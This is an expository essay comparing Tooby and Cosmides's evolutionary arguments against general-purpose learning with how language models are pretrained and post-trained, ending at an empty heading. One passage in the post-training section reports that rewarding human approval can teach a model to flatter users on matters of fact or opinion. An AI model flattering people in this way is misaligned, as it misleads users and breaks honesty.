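# Evolutionary psychology's case against general-purpose learning, and the evidence from large language models

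## Specialised minds, general learners and how language models are trained

Evolutionary psychology studies the mind as a product of natural selection. It took its present form in the late 1980s and early 1990s around the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby, who worked together at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Their best-known claim is that no creature could survive and reproduce with general-purpose learning alone, so the human mind must contain many mechanisms that evolved for particular problems, such as choosing food, recognising faces or acquiring a grammar. The linguist Noam Chomsky had already made a similar argument about language. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have reopened the question. A single general training procedure produces them, yet they do things that both arguments seemed to rule out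 for any such procedure.

### The Standard Social Science Model

Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, named the view they opposed the Standard Social Science Model and reconstructed the reasoning behind it. Infants are much the same everywhere, while adults differ profoundly from one group to the next. A constant cannot explain a variable, so whatever infants share cannot explain the differences between adults. Infants also lack nearly every adult skill, so they must acquire these skills from outside, and the obvious source is the society they are born into. On this view, culture makes the individual mind and is itself made by earlier culture, which leaves psychology with the study of learning. The learning mechanisms must be free of content and able to absorb any message equally well, because otherwise human nature would itself shape culture.

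Few people held this view in such a bare form. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz dismissed the blank slate as a straw man and compared the mind to a computer that gets its programs from culture. Tooby and Cosmides thought Geertz's view was effectively the same, with blank procedures in place of a blank slate. They admitted that their sketch glossed over real differences among hundreds of thinkers, but held that their arguments applied to the standard theories as usually presented, including those that add a few drives such as hunger and thirst.

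They accepted that infants are alike but rejected the conclusion that the model rests on. Absence at birth does little to prove that a trait is learned, since babies are born without teeth and nobody learns to grow them. The same inborn mechanism can also produce different behaviour if it responds to circumstances. If identical jukeboxes all over the world each chose a song by location and date, every jukebox in Rio would play one song and every jukebox in Beijing another, without any learning. Their most serious objection was that the model requires a psychology that could neither do what people do nor have evolved.

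Evolutionary psychologists proposed instead that the mind has many evolved mechanisms, each suited to a problem that human ancestors faced repeatedly. On this account, people are flexible because they combine more instincts than other animals have. The account also allows for general mechanisms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* quotes a 2007 paper from the same school, which says that the mind presumably contains some relatively content-free programs, but that these are useful only in tandem with specialised ones. The claim is therefore that general learning is not enough, and evidence that people do some general learning does not refute it.

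### The terms of the debate

*Fitness* is a trait's contribution to the spread of the genes that produce it, including through relatives. The standard example is Hamilton's rule, after the biologist W. D. Hamilton. A disposition to help a relative has an advantage when C < rB, where C is the reproduction the helper loses, B is the reproduction the relative gains, and r is the probability that the two share a given gene by common descent. For full siblings r is one half, so the sibling must gain more than twice what the helper loses. None of this requires an animal to aim at fitness. *From Evolution to Adaptations to Behavior* (Cosmides and Tooby, 1995) argues that organisms execute adaptations and do not pursue fitness. For example, a newly hatched herring gull pecks at the red dot on its mother's beak and the mother regurgitates food, but neither bird needs to represent descendants.

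An *adaptive problem* is one that recurred over evolutionary time and whose solution promoted reproduction, so chess does not qualify, however hard it may be. Cosmides, Tooby and Barkow (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the same volume, give avoiding predators as an example of an adaptive problem.

A *domain-general* mechanism applies the same procedure to every kind of content. The classic example is association, which links any two things that regularly occur together, such as a bell and food or a word and an object. A *domain-specific* mechanism has procedures or built-in information that suit one kind of problem. An example is the bug detector in the frog's retina, which can be simple because insects resemble one another in ways that objects in general do not.

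*Innate* means supplied by the evolved developmental programme and not acquired through learning. Teeth are innate in this sense although they arrive late.

A *module* is a functionally specialised part of a mind or network, such as a system that only recognises faces. The philosopher Jerry Fodor popularised the term in 1983 with a list of nine typical features, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) shows that domain specificity and innateness are separate items on that list. Fodor considered encapsulation the most important feature, meaning that the system cannot draw on information stored elsewhere in the mind. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them and found them equal. Fodor confined modules largely to perception and language. Evolutionary psychologists defended *massive modularity*,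 the thesis that the mind consists largely or wholly of evolved, specialised mechanisms, including those for reasoning and decision-making. They also used a less demanding definition of a module, which required only functional specialisation. In *Modularity in Cognition*, Barrett and Kurzban objected that critics kept attacking Fodor's list instead of this definition.

### Three separate questions

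These terms have so many senses that people on both sides often argue past each other. In *Domains, Brains and Evolution*, Wheeler and Atkinson proposed some "conceptual spring-cleaning". Much of the confusion goes away if we ask separately whether the learning procedure is specialised for its subject matter, whether the knowledge is innate, and whether the mature system is divided into specialised parts.

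The innateness question has to be about knowledge, because every theory needs some innate machinery for learning. Tooby and Cosmides made this point themselves. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner and Chomsky both assumed evolved mechanisms, but Skinner's were laws of conditioning that apply to everything, while Chomsky's were specific to language.

The answers to these questions can differ. Samuels (2026), in *Modularity*, describes a view on which newborns have only perceptual systems and general learning mechanisms, and experience builds any further systems that adults possess. Reading is plausibly one such system, since writing is far too recent for natural selection to have produced a specialised system for it. A review published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science calls reading important to the psychologist Cecilia Heyes's argument that general learning can install a specialised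 ability. Conversely, a few general devices could draw on a store of innate, specialised information. In *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, Samuels set a rival model of this kind against the massively modular one. In another example, rats quickly learn to avoid a food that made them sick, but in an experiment by Garcia and Koelling they could not learn to connect sickness with a light or a sound.

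| Case | Specialised learning procedure? | Innate knowledge? | Specialised parts in the mature system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One undifferentiated associative network | No | No | No |
| Reading, on Heyes's account | No | No | Yes |
| General devices with an innate library | No | Yes | No |
| Chomsky's language faculty | Yes | Yes, about grammar in general | Yes |
| Food aversion in rats | Yes | Only that food, not light or sound, goes with sickness | Yes |

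Specialised parts in an adult brain or a trained network are weak evidence that those parts are innate, because a general learning procedure can also produce them.

### Two tests and seven arguments

Tooby and Cosmides held every proposed design for a mind to two standards. The first, *solvability*, is that the design must be able to do what people are known to do, given the information people actually have. They took the method from Chomsky. It suited grammar well because speakers sort sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical ones, so a researcher can state exactly what a mechanism has to produce and then work out whether conditioning, for example, could produce it. Nobody could run such a check on "religion" or "marriage", and in their view vague learning theories had survived for that reason.

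The second standard is *evolvability*, which means that natural selection must have been able to produce the design. This requires much more than a working mechanism.

- The design must handle every task that reproduction involves, over thousands of generations.
- It must do so at least roughly as well as the specialised mechanisms of other primates, or selection would not have let it replace them.
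- It must not rely on help that the world does not supply. A theory of grammar learning fails if it assumes that parents routinely correct their children's grammar.
- It must not explain useful knowledge by saying that people copy it from others, unless it also explains how the others came by it.
- It must not include complex abilities that solved no adaptive problem, unless they are by-products of abilities that did.

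They closed their case with a summary of seven arguments.

1. A learner has to tell success from failure, but no observable sign of success holds across all tasks, and individuals cannot observe fitness, the one thing the tasks have in common.
2. A mechanism with built-in information about its problem works faster and more safely than one that must find the same information by trial and error.
3. No known general strategy solves certain problems that people solve routinely, among them learning a grammar and, Tooby and Cosmides believed, all problems of motivation.
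4. Different problems need incompatible solutions, since the qualities of a nutritious food are not those of a good mate.
5. Some useful regularities link a cue to consequences that no individual can perceive, so selection can build in a response to them but a learner cannot discover them.
6. Possible actions and interpretations multiply so fast that a learner without built-in guidance grinds to a halt.
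7. A mind that combines general and specialised mechanisms can do anything a purely general mind can do, as well or better.

A counterexample would threaten some of these arguments more than others. The arguments from efficiency and from combining both kinds of mechanism are comparative and would favour specialisation even if a general learner could succeed. The arguments from the criterion of success, from unobservable regularities and from multiplying possibilities are meant to show that a general learner could not succeed at all. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cosmides and Tooby relied on these last three when they restated their case in 1994.

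### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. It takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next *token*, which may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A separate program cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a number, so the network works on sequences of numbers.

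*Pretraining* starts from random weights. The network receives passages from an enormous collection of text, and at each position it assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The *prediction loss* at that position is the negative logarithm of this probability. If the network gave the right token a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.69; if it gave one in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6; certainty would bring it to zero. The average over a batch of N tokens is

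L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

where θ stands for all the weights and xₜ for the token at position t.

*Gradient descent* is the procedure that lowers this number. For each weight, the training program calculates how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here ∇L(θ) is the list of those slopes and η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this for each batch until the network has processed trillions of tokens. Neither formula contains anything about nouns, faces or kin. The procedure is domain-general in the sense that the same rule applies to a sonnet, a tax form and the record of a chess game. But engineers choose the network's layout and its training text, and both choices favour some generalisations over others.

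Pretraining produces a system that continues text, and *post-training* turns it into an assistant. Developers first collect good responses to many requests and train the network on them with the same prediction loss as before. The model then writes several answers of its own, and each receives a score, called the *reward*. The score may come from a second network that has learned to predict which answers human raters prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Training then makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The adjustments still follow a gradient, but it now depends on the quality of a whole answer rather than the prediction of the next token.

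### Why language models look like a counterexample

Tooby and Cosmides wrote that every decade or so, a new technology revives the hope of a general learner. Their examples ranged from wax impressions and telephone switching to parallel distributed processing, the 1980s neural-network research from which language models descend. They expected this hope to fail each time because they considered the need for content-specific structure "a logical inevitability". In support, they cited then-recent work by Steven Pinker and Alan Prince, who had found that such networks could not master even the English past tense.

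One working exception refutes a claim of logical inevitability. Language models start as random numbers, yet after training they form the past tense without trouble, converse, translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how people have used this success to argue against nativism, the view that important knowledge is innate. The most vulnerable nativist claim is that no amount of exposure to language could, on its own, teach the syntax that children acquire. A machine that learned syntax from text counts against this claim even if it needed far more text than any child hears. Other statements by Tooby and Cosmides are harder to refute this way. Their third argument is only about the general strategies *known* in 1992, so a later invention does not make it false.

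Some people draw the opposite lesson, that the models vindicate innate structure, since engineers had to build biases in to make them work. King (2024) describes this argument in *Large Language Models and the Rationalist-Empiricist Debate* and rejects it. King also doubts that the models tell us anything about humans until someone shows that the two learn in the same way. That doubt is fair when the question is how children learn or what evolution built, but it has less force against a claim about what general learning could ever achieve, because such a claim covers machines as well as people. A language model can therefore pass the solvability test for grammar. This does not show that a general learner could pass the evolvability test, because no language model has had to find food, avoid predators or raise young, and people supplied its text, loss function and rewards.

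## Whether a general learner can tell success from failure

Engineers decide what counts as a good result when they train a language model, but nobody makes that decision for an animal. Tooby and Cosmides list this difficulty first among their reasons why general-purpose learning is not enough. *Evolutionary psychology versus Fodor* (2007) calls it the error argument.

### The error argument

Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, gave the argument its most compact form. Combined with the 1992 version, it has six steps:

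1. An animal that learns by trial and error needs a criterion of success, because otherwise it cannot tell which of its attempts to repeat.
2. What counts as success differs from one kind of problem to another.
3. The only thing that all these successes have in common is that they promote fitness.
4. No individual can observe how much an act contributes to its fitness, so fitness cannot serve as the criterion.
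5. A general learner therefore has no usable criterion, and evolution must have built in a separate one for each kind of problem.
6. The mind must therefore contain at least as many specialised mechanisms as there are problems with incompatible definitions of success.

Their main example is about relatives. Imagine a hunter-gatherer who has only general learning mechanisms and somehow discovers that sex produces children. Having sex at every opportunity would be a mistake, because some partners would be close relatives and inbreeding greatly reduces fitness. If the hunter-gatherer somehow discovers this too, avoiding relatives in everything would also be a mistake, because an individual who never helps them loses fitness. Sex with a brother is therefore an error, but so is withholding help from him, at least when the help satisfies Hamilton's rule. What counts as an error is different again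 in other situations, such as being cheated in trade or being eaten by a lion.

The argument matters most for motivation. Cosmides and Tooby listed several problems that they thought no general mechanism could solve, including nutrition, incest avoidance, sexual jealousy and predator avoidance. They then extended the list to "any kind of information-processing problem that involves motivation". They reasoned that knowledge alone does not determine what an animal should do. Two people can know equally well that a child is hungry, and only one may want to feed it. They believed that brains evolved to acquire knowledge only because it improves action, and that psychologists had missed this by studying how people acquire knowledge and neglecting how people regulate action.

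### Many criteria without many learners

The first five steps are strong as applied to behaviour. The sixth does not follow, because one learning mechanism can serve several criteria. A rat can learn to press a lever for food when it is hungry, for water when it is thirsty, or to stop an electric shock. Hunger, thirst and pain are separate criteria, but the rat may learn in all three cases by the same process of repeating whatever worked. Wheeler and Atkinson distinguish mechanisms from information, and on that distinction a criterion of success could be information that a general mechanism uses.

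Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, accepted that people could not have evolved as purely general problem solvers, since such a mind would have no problems to solve and no way of knowing when it had solved one. Their theory therefore includes evolved motives, among them hunger, safety, love, sexual gratification, social status and a sense of accomplishment. Each motive sets a goal but does not specify how to reach it. A hungry child can cry for its mother, copy someone who has found food, repeat what worked yesterday or make a plan. Whichever mechanism produced the attempt, the child can tell whether it worked by whether its hunger eases.

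They drew some of their evidence from birds. The biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on long strings. To reach it, a raven had to pull up some string with its beak, hold it with a foot and repeat this several times. Some ravens managed it suddenly, soon after they first saw the problem, and they did not pull strings with rocks on the end. House sparrows have learned to open bus station doors by triggering the automatic sensors. Hunger already existed when these species evolved, but neither of these problems did. The raven experiment is better evidence that ravens can reach a goal in flexible ways than that they have a single general learner, since each movement may be innate and only the sequence new.

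Evolved motives also reduce the number of separate criteria for success that a mind needs. An animal that misjudges distances falls over and misses its prey, so pain and hunger already penalise poor depth perception, which Tooby and Cosmides gave as an example of a task with its own standard of success. A mind needs a separate criterion only for mistakes that its existing rewards don't penalise. Incest is plausibly one such mistake, because it mostly harms the offspring and need not feel like a failure at the time.

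Tooby and Cosmides considered adding drives to a general learner and rejected the idea. They wrote that a few drives might explain why an animal does not die of hunger or thirst within days, but not why it helps relatives, guards its mate or forages efficiently. This is a good objection to a short list of drives, but it is much weaker against a list that includes love, status and safety.

Fodor replied to Cosmides and Tooby in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000) that there could be "perfectly general learning mechanisms that are born knowing a lot". He was discussing the poverty of the stimulus, but the point also applies to criteria for success. A learner could be born knowing that sex with siblings is bad and that helping them is good, and use one general procedure to act on both.

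Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005), in *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, called Fodor's statement "baffling". A mechanism with the innate knowledge that other people's open sores should be avoided will do better where sores are dangerous than where they are harmless, so it is not general across all the environments it might face. This is true, but it uses a different sense of "general". A procedure can treat every kind of content the same way even if the information it starts with suits only one kind of world.

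The two sides disagree less here than their language suggests. Tooby and colleagues were happy to accept the label "massive modularity" if it meant only that the brain has many more evolved specialisations than researchers had traditionally believed. A general learner with a long list of evolved rewards partly fits that description. *Evolutionary psychology versus Fodor* concludes that Fodor dismissed Cosmides and Tooby's arguments too easily. That seems fair for the error argument, because Fodor's general learner would still need some innate information about what to pursue.

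### A learning subsystem and a steering subsystem

A recent theory of the brain shows how evolved rewards and general learning might fit together. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, divides the brain into two interacting systems. The *learning subsystem* produces useless outputs at first and improves with experience. Byrnes estimates that it makes up more than 90% of the human brain, including the cortex. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains species-specific circuits and sends the learning subsystem its rewards. In this theory, squirrels and people can have roughly similar learning algorithms but learn very different things because their rewards differ. In Byrnes's deliberately simplified example, a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts in the autumn, and a person's rewards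 high social status.

In 2016, the Asterisk article's author made a related proposal that evolution built many highly specific cost functions, each of which might train a different part of the cortex. A *cost function* is a formula that measures error, such as a language model's prediction loss.

Byrnes's theory needs more specialised machinery than a list of drives. The genome cannot specify which neurons in the cortex will come to represent a sibling or a debt, so the steering subsystem has no direct access to such concepts and needs its own detectors. It also cannot leave everything to reward, because some errors are fatal the first time. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead and makes them run, so they don't have to learn about hawks by trial and error. If Byrnes is right, the brain needs many evolved ways of evaluating outcomes, as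 Cosmides and Tooby argued, but they were wrong to infer that it needs equally many ways of learning.

### Prediction as a general criterion

Tooby and Cosmides wrote that no usable criterion of success applies across domains. Prediction is a counterexample. Suppose that a language model reads a recipe as far as "fold in the" and gives a probability of 0.2 to the word that actually follows, "flour". If the word is a single token, the loss is

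−ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61 nats

A *nat* is the unit of information used with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits. Now suppose the model is given a proof up to the words "suppose that n is" and assigns a probability of 0.2 to the next word, "even". The loss is again 1.61 nats.

The same rule corrects the network in both cases, with no separate definition of error for cookery or number theory. Before the network produces probabilities, it computes a score for every possible token. If it gave a token probability p, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's score is p − 1 if the token came next and p if it didn't. For both "flour" and "even", the slope is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so training raises the score. It lowers the scores of all the other tokens, and pushes hardest on those to which the network gave the highest probabilities.

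Prediction also avoids the problem that nobody can observe fitness. In language model training, the right answer is the next word of the text, so the training program can compare it with the prediction immediately. Animals can check their predictions too, since their senses soon reveal what happens next. Even depth perception can improve in this way, because predicting how a scene will look after a step to the left requires getting the distances right. A general learner can therefore have a uniform and observable criterion for acquiring knowledge.

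### Why prediction does not settle what to do

In 1994, Cosmides and Tooby made a narrower claim, that no general criterion of success is "correlated with fitness". Prediction loss does not refute this claim. Suppose a model reads two stories about a man and a lion, one in which he escapes and one in which he dies, and gives the same probability to each ending. The loss is the same for both, although the man would care a great deal which one came true. Similarly, an accurate prediction of what relatives usually do for one another does not determine whether to help a particular brother.

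An animal could instead choose actions that make its predictions come true. But the easiest surroundings to predict are dark, quiet and empty, and an animal that stayed there would starve. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, replied that animals do not expect to live in such places. Evolution has given each species expectations that suit its way of life, so a starving animal is in a state it did not expect. The reply may be correct, but it reintroduces evolved criteria for success in the form of expectations.

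A language model that can predict what a good programmer will type next can also write programs, because it reproduces the choices of programmers who had already applied a criterion of their own. They kept the code that worked and deleted much of the code that did not. The model's ability therefore does not show that prediction alone is enough for action.

### "Reward is enough"

Some AI researchers believe that general learning can produce intelligent action if it has a reward to maximise. In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and colleagues proposed that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve to maximise the reward an agent gets from acting in its environment. They had in mind *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total over time. They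 agreed that prediction alone does not select actions.

Silver and colleagues gave the example of a squirrel whose only reward is to be free of hunger. To earn it, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, move skilfully, plan where to hide its store, remember the hiding places and mislead squirrels that might steal from it. Cosmides and Tooby would expect a specialised mechanism for many of these tasks. Silver and colleagues expected one goal in a sufficiently rich environment to produce all the abilities, without a designer adding each one. They pointed to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. It started with the rules and a reward for winning, and discovered strategies in each game that nobody had taught it.

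*Reward Is Enough* seriously challenges the step from many problems to many learning mechanisms, but it does much less to explain where an animal gets the right reward. A mother squirrel that cared only about her own hunger would stop nursing, because producing milk makes her need more food. She would become very good at finding nuts but leave no surviving young. The paper is about how abilities arise once a reward exists, and Silver and colleagues thought that many different rewards could produce intelligence. The choice of reward is crucial to the error argument, because most rewards that would make an animal clever would not make it reproduce.

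Critics have also doubted that a single number can express all of an agent's goals. Peter Vamplew, Benjamin Smith, Johan Källström and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough*, argued that agents often have several conflicting objectives. An agent that receives a separate reward for each objective can adjust the balance between them as circumstances change, whereas a single total fixes the balance in advance. They added that animals appear to have several rewards, which fits Chiappe and MacDonald's account of evolved motives better than the example of the hungry squirrel.

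A second, mathematical objection is that some tasks cannot be expressed by a standard reward, which depends only on the current situation and the action the agent takes in it. David Abel, Will Dabney, Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proved this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). Suppose we want a driver to keep to the same side of the road in two towns, but don't mind which side. If driving on the left in both towns earns the maximum reward, and so does driving on the right in both, then either side is a best choice in each town. Driving on the left in one town and on the right in the other must then also earn the maximum, which is what we wanted to rule out. A designer can get round this by including the driver's earlier choice in the description of the situation. Precup and Singh worked on both this proof and *Reward Is Enough*.

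### Who supplies the criterion in post-training

The post-training of language models resembles the arrangement Chiappe and MacDonald proposed, in which one learner has many rewards. Suppose a model writes four programs in answer to a request, and two pass their tests. The passing programs receive a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the average is 0.5. In a simple version of the method, each answer's weight in the update is its reward minus this average. Training therefore makes the two passing programs more probable, with a weight of +0.5 each, and the two failing ones less probable, with a weight of −0.5 each. If the model writes four letters of condolence instead, and a judge gives two of them 1 and the other two 0, the weights are the same. The update rule does not change with the subject, but the test suite cannot score the letters, and the judge of letters may be no use for the programs.

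People supply these criteria, directly or indirectly. Programmers write the tests, and mathematicians or teachers provide the answers that a program uses to check a model's solutions. For conversation, developers often rely on the network that has learned raters' preferences. They may also have a language model judge responses by a set of written principles. That model learned the meaning of words such as "honest" and "harmful" through general training, which is more than Cosmides and Tooby would have expected of a general learner. But people wrote the principles and decided that the model being trained should be honest.

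Post-training also shows that a criterion can work in one domain and fail in another. Human approval is about as general a measure of success as developers have, and it works reasonably well for tone and clarity. But people tend to prefer answers that agree with them on matters of fact or opinion, so rewarding approval can teach a model to flatter. Developers who want a model to tell users when they are wrong have to reward accuracy separately.

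## Regularities that no individual can observe

An animal can learn from rewards such as hunger and pain about consequences that it lives to feel. Other consequences affect its offspring, or show a pattern only across many lives. Cosmides and Tooby's second argument is that natural selection can respond to such patterns, while a purely general learner would never find them.

### Why selection can register what a learner cannot

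Inbreeding is one of Cosmides and Tooby's clearest examples. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of the children of unrelated parents die before adulthood, and 45% of the children of siblings do. Among couples with four children, about 35% of unrelated couples will lose two or more, and about 39% of sibling couples will lose one or none, so no couple could work out the harm of inbreeding from its own family. But the unrelated couples will raise 2.8 children to adulthood on average and the sibling couples 2.2, so a gene that makes people avoid sex with siblings tends to spread, even if nobody notices the difference. They compared selection to an experiment that "counts up" the results of alternative designs over millions of individuals and thousands of generations.

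Tooby and Cosmides also gave the example of pregnancy sickness. Margie Profet hypothesized that nausea keeps pregnant women away from plant toxins that could damage the embryo. A woman can taste the plant, but any harm appears months later, after she has eaten hundreds of other things.

Such hidden links exist, but an evolved reward can often stand in for fitness. For example, a rat that dislikes feeling sick can learn for itself which foods to avoid. The argument is strongest where no such signal exists, as with incest. Cosmides and Tooby accepted that some kind of inductive learning might detect some regularities, but thought it could not detect many others.

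Selection also has limits, because it can build in responses only to patterns that last for many generations. It cannot give an animal knowledge of which berries grow in a particular valley this year. A community that remembered the histories of many families might notice the harm inbreeding does, so culture could supply this kind of information instead of selection.

### Hamilton's rule and biased teachers

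Helping relatives raises a harder problem, because the learner must know how much to help. Under Hamilton's rule, a woman should help her full brother when C < ½B, where C is her cost and B is his benefit. Her brother's genes do best if she helps whenever ½C < B, because he receives the whole benefit and shares only half of her genes. Their mother is equally related to both children, so her genes do best if the daughter helps whenever C < B.

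Suppose that helping would cost the sister 3 units of reproduction and bring her brother 4.

| Person | Gains from the help when | With C = 3 and B = 4 | Net effect | Should favour the help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sister | C < ½B | 3 < 2 is false | ½ × 4 − 3 = −1 | No |
| Brother | ½C < B | 1.5 < 4 is true | 4 − ½ × 3 = +2.5 | Yes |
| Mother | C < B | 3 < 4 is true | ½ × 4 − ½ × 3 = +0.5 | Yes |

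The sister should refuse, but her brother and mother both gain by urging her to help. Cosmides and Tooby concluded that selection should have given relatives a tendency to teach her the wrong rule. She cannot correct the lesson from experience, because nothing she sees afterwards shows whether she helped too much or too little. If the brother is a half-brother with the same mother, she should help only when C < ¼B. The mother's rule is still C < B, so her advice would be even further from the sister's interests.

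Biased teachers are still useful, though. With a benefit of 4, all three agree that the sister should help if it costs her less than 2. She and her mother disagree only when the cost is between 2 and 4, so a girl who simply obeyed her mother would make mistakes only in that range. She could also learn to discount her mother's advice, but she could not learn from observation how much to discount it. The example therefore shows that a learner would lack one specific piece of information, the proper weight to put on a brother's interests, but could still learn something useful about helping him.

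### What rats and monkeys are prepared to learn

If selection has supplied information in advance, animals should learn some connections more easily than others that are just as noticeable. Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, gave rats sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a noise when they licked it. They then made some of the rats sick, with radiation or an injection, and gave others electric shocks to the feet. Later, the rats that had been made sick avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, while the shocked rats avoided the light and noise more than the taste. If the taste had been easier to notice, both groups would have avoided it more.

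The experiment had no control groups, a serious weakness that Domjan (2015) explains in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*. Sickness alone might make rats wary of any new taste, and shock alone might make them nervous of lights and noises, even if they had learned no association. Domjan and Van Miller found that both effects exist but soon wear off. They then gave rats a shock and an illness on different days, and paired a taste or a light with only one of them. After a single pairing, the rats almost completely avoided a taste that had come before sickness or a light that had come before shock. They showed no sign of learning to associate a taste with shock or a light with sickness.

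Adult rats might also have learned from earlier meals that tastes go with stomach trouble. To test this, Domjan and a colleague used one-day-old pups. Their eyes and ears were still closed, so the researchers replaced the light with the feel of a cardboard floor. The pups connected taste with sickness and cardboard with shock, but not the reverse. By Domjan's count, fewer than a dozen studies of this famous result have used the full design, but they are strong evidence that the bias is innate.

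Taste aversion in rats is a weaker example of a hidden regularity, because a rat can perceive both the taste and the sickness. Its bias toward blaming taste for sickness spares it from testing every light and sound as a possible cause, when each test could kill it. This supports Tooby and Cosmides's argument from efficiency more directly than their argument from unobservable regularities.

Snakes are similar, since a monkey could in principle see another die of a bite. Rhesus monkeys do not seem to be born with a strong fear of snakes. In a 1980 experiment summarised in PsychTable's *Wariness Around Snakes*, most of the ten wild-reared monkeys showed considerable fear of snakes, while most of the ten laboratory-reared monkeys reacted only mildly.

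Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, tested whether monkeys learn this fear more easily than others. They filmed two monkeys reacting with terror to a snake, then edited the film so that the same reaction seemed to be to either a toy snake or artificial flowers. Each of 22 laboratory-reared monkeys watched one version over 12 sessions. The researchers then put food behind a real toy snake or real artificial flowers and timed how long the monkeys took to reach for it. The monkeys that had watched the snake film now hesitated and showed signs of fear, while those that had watched the flower film reached as quickly as before. A second experiment, with 20 monkeys, found the same difference between a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. In earlier work, monkeys had learned about as quickly when flowers signalled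 a reward as when snakes did, so the flowers were not simply hard to learn about.

Children have not shown the same preference. In *Stimulus fear-relevance and the vicarious learning pathway to childhood fears*, Askew, Dunne and colleagues (2013) showed children aged 6 to 11 pictures of animals or flowers, some next to frightened faces. In three experiments, with 64, 59 and 82 children, the faces generally made children more afraid of whatever they appeared with. Flowers and caterpillars produced about as much learning as unfamiliar Australian marsupials, and snakes produced no more than the marsupials did. Askew and colleagues discuss the psychologist Graham Davey's proposal that adults learn to fear snakes easily because they already expect snakes to be harmful.

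Davey's explanation does not apply to the laboratory monkeys, because they had no earlier experience of snakes or flowers. The experiments with children used a much weaker lesson, a photograph of a face, and relied on what children said and where they placed a toy figure. But if children are prepared to fear snakes, the experiments should probably still have shown some advantage. The evidence for preparation is therefore good in rhesus monkeys but unsettled in children.

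Ohman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, proposed an evolved fear module that works automatically, resists conscious control and has its own brain circuit. The monkey experiments fit this proposal, but also fit a general learning process that connects snake-like shapes with fear more readily than other shapes.

### How people recognise siblings

Nobody can see how many genes two people share, so a mind that follows Hamilton's rule needs observable cues of kinship. In 2007 Debra Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides published a study of these cues, based on more than 600 people. An older child can see its mother caring for a new baby, which is strong evidence that the baby is a sibling. A younger child never saw its older siblings as newborns, but it can rely on how long they have lived together. UCSB, Tooby and Cosmides's university, reported that participants felt more altruistic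 towards people these cues marked as siblings, and more averse to sex with them. The same information about kinship therefore seems to strengthen one motive and weaken another, as the error argument requires.

The researchers concluded that socialisation by parents and peers was not the main cause, according to UCSB. That is hard to establish from a survey. A child who watches its mother care for a baby also hears that the baby is its brother, and hears how people should treat brothers. Later results have been mixed:

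- Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, predicted that a small age gap with a sister would matter only to men who had not seen their mother care for her as a baby. In these men, a gap of less than about three years did go with stronger aversion.
- *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* found that years spent living with a sibling of the same sex affected disgust and moral judgement, but years with a sibling of the other sex did not show this pattern. This is awkward for the theory, although the sample was small.
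- *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* found that living together had more influence on relations between siblings than genetic relatedness did. A mind that judges kinship by shared childhood would behave this way, but so would people who simply grow fond of those they live with.

The anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed in 1891 that people who grow up closely together develop a mutual sexual aversion. The best test involves unrelated children raised like siblings, because avoidance between them brings no genetic benefit. Israeli kibbutzim, where children grew up in communal peer groups, seemed to offer such a test. PsychTable's *Incest Avoidance* summarises a 1971 study by Joseph Shepher, who found no sexual activity between members of the same peer group among the 65 second-generation members of one kibbutz. He also found that none of 2,769 marriages across all kibbutzim were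 between members of the same peer group. In *Evolutionary Psychology and the Generation of Culture, Part I* (1989), Tooby and Cosmides argued that such mistaken avoidance can be especially informative, because it helps reveal which cue the mind uses.

But people can be attracted to someone and marry someone else. In *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*, Shor and Simchai (2009) reported that people raised in kibbutzim had often been attracted to their peers. Members of a peer group were also close in age, so marriages between them would be fairly rare if women tended to marry older men. Shor and Simchai defended their conclusions against other researchers' objections in *Exposing the Myth of Sexual Aversion in the Israeli Kibbutzim* (2012).

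Wolf's *Incest Avoidance and the Incest Taboos* describes "minor marriages" in China and Taiwan, in which families adopted baby girls and raised them to marry a son of the household. These couples had fewer children and divorced more often than couples who first met as adults. This is better evidence of aversion than the kibbutz marriages because it doesn't require counting weddings that never happened, although harsh treatment of the adopted girls might also have harmed their marriages.

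### How much has to be innate

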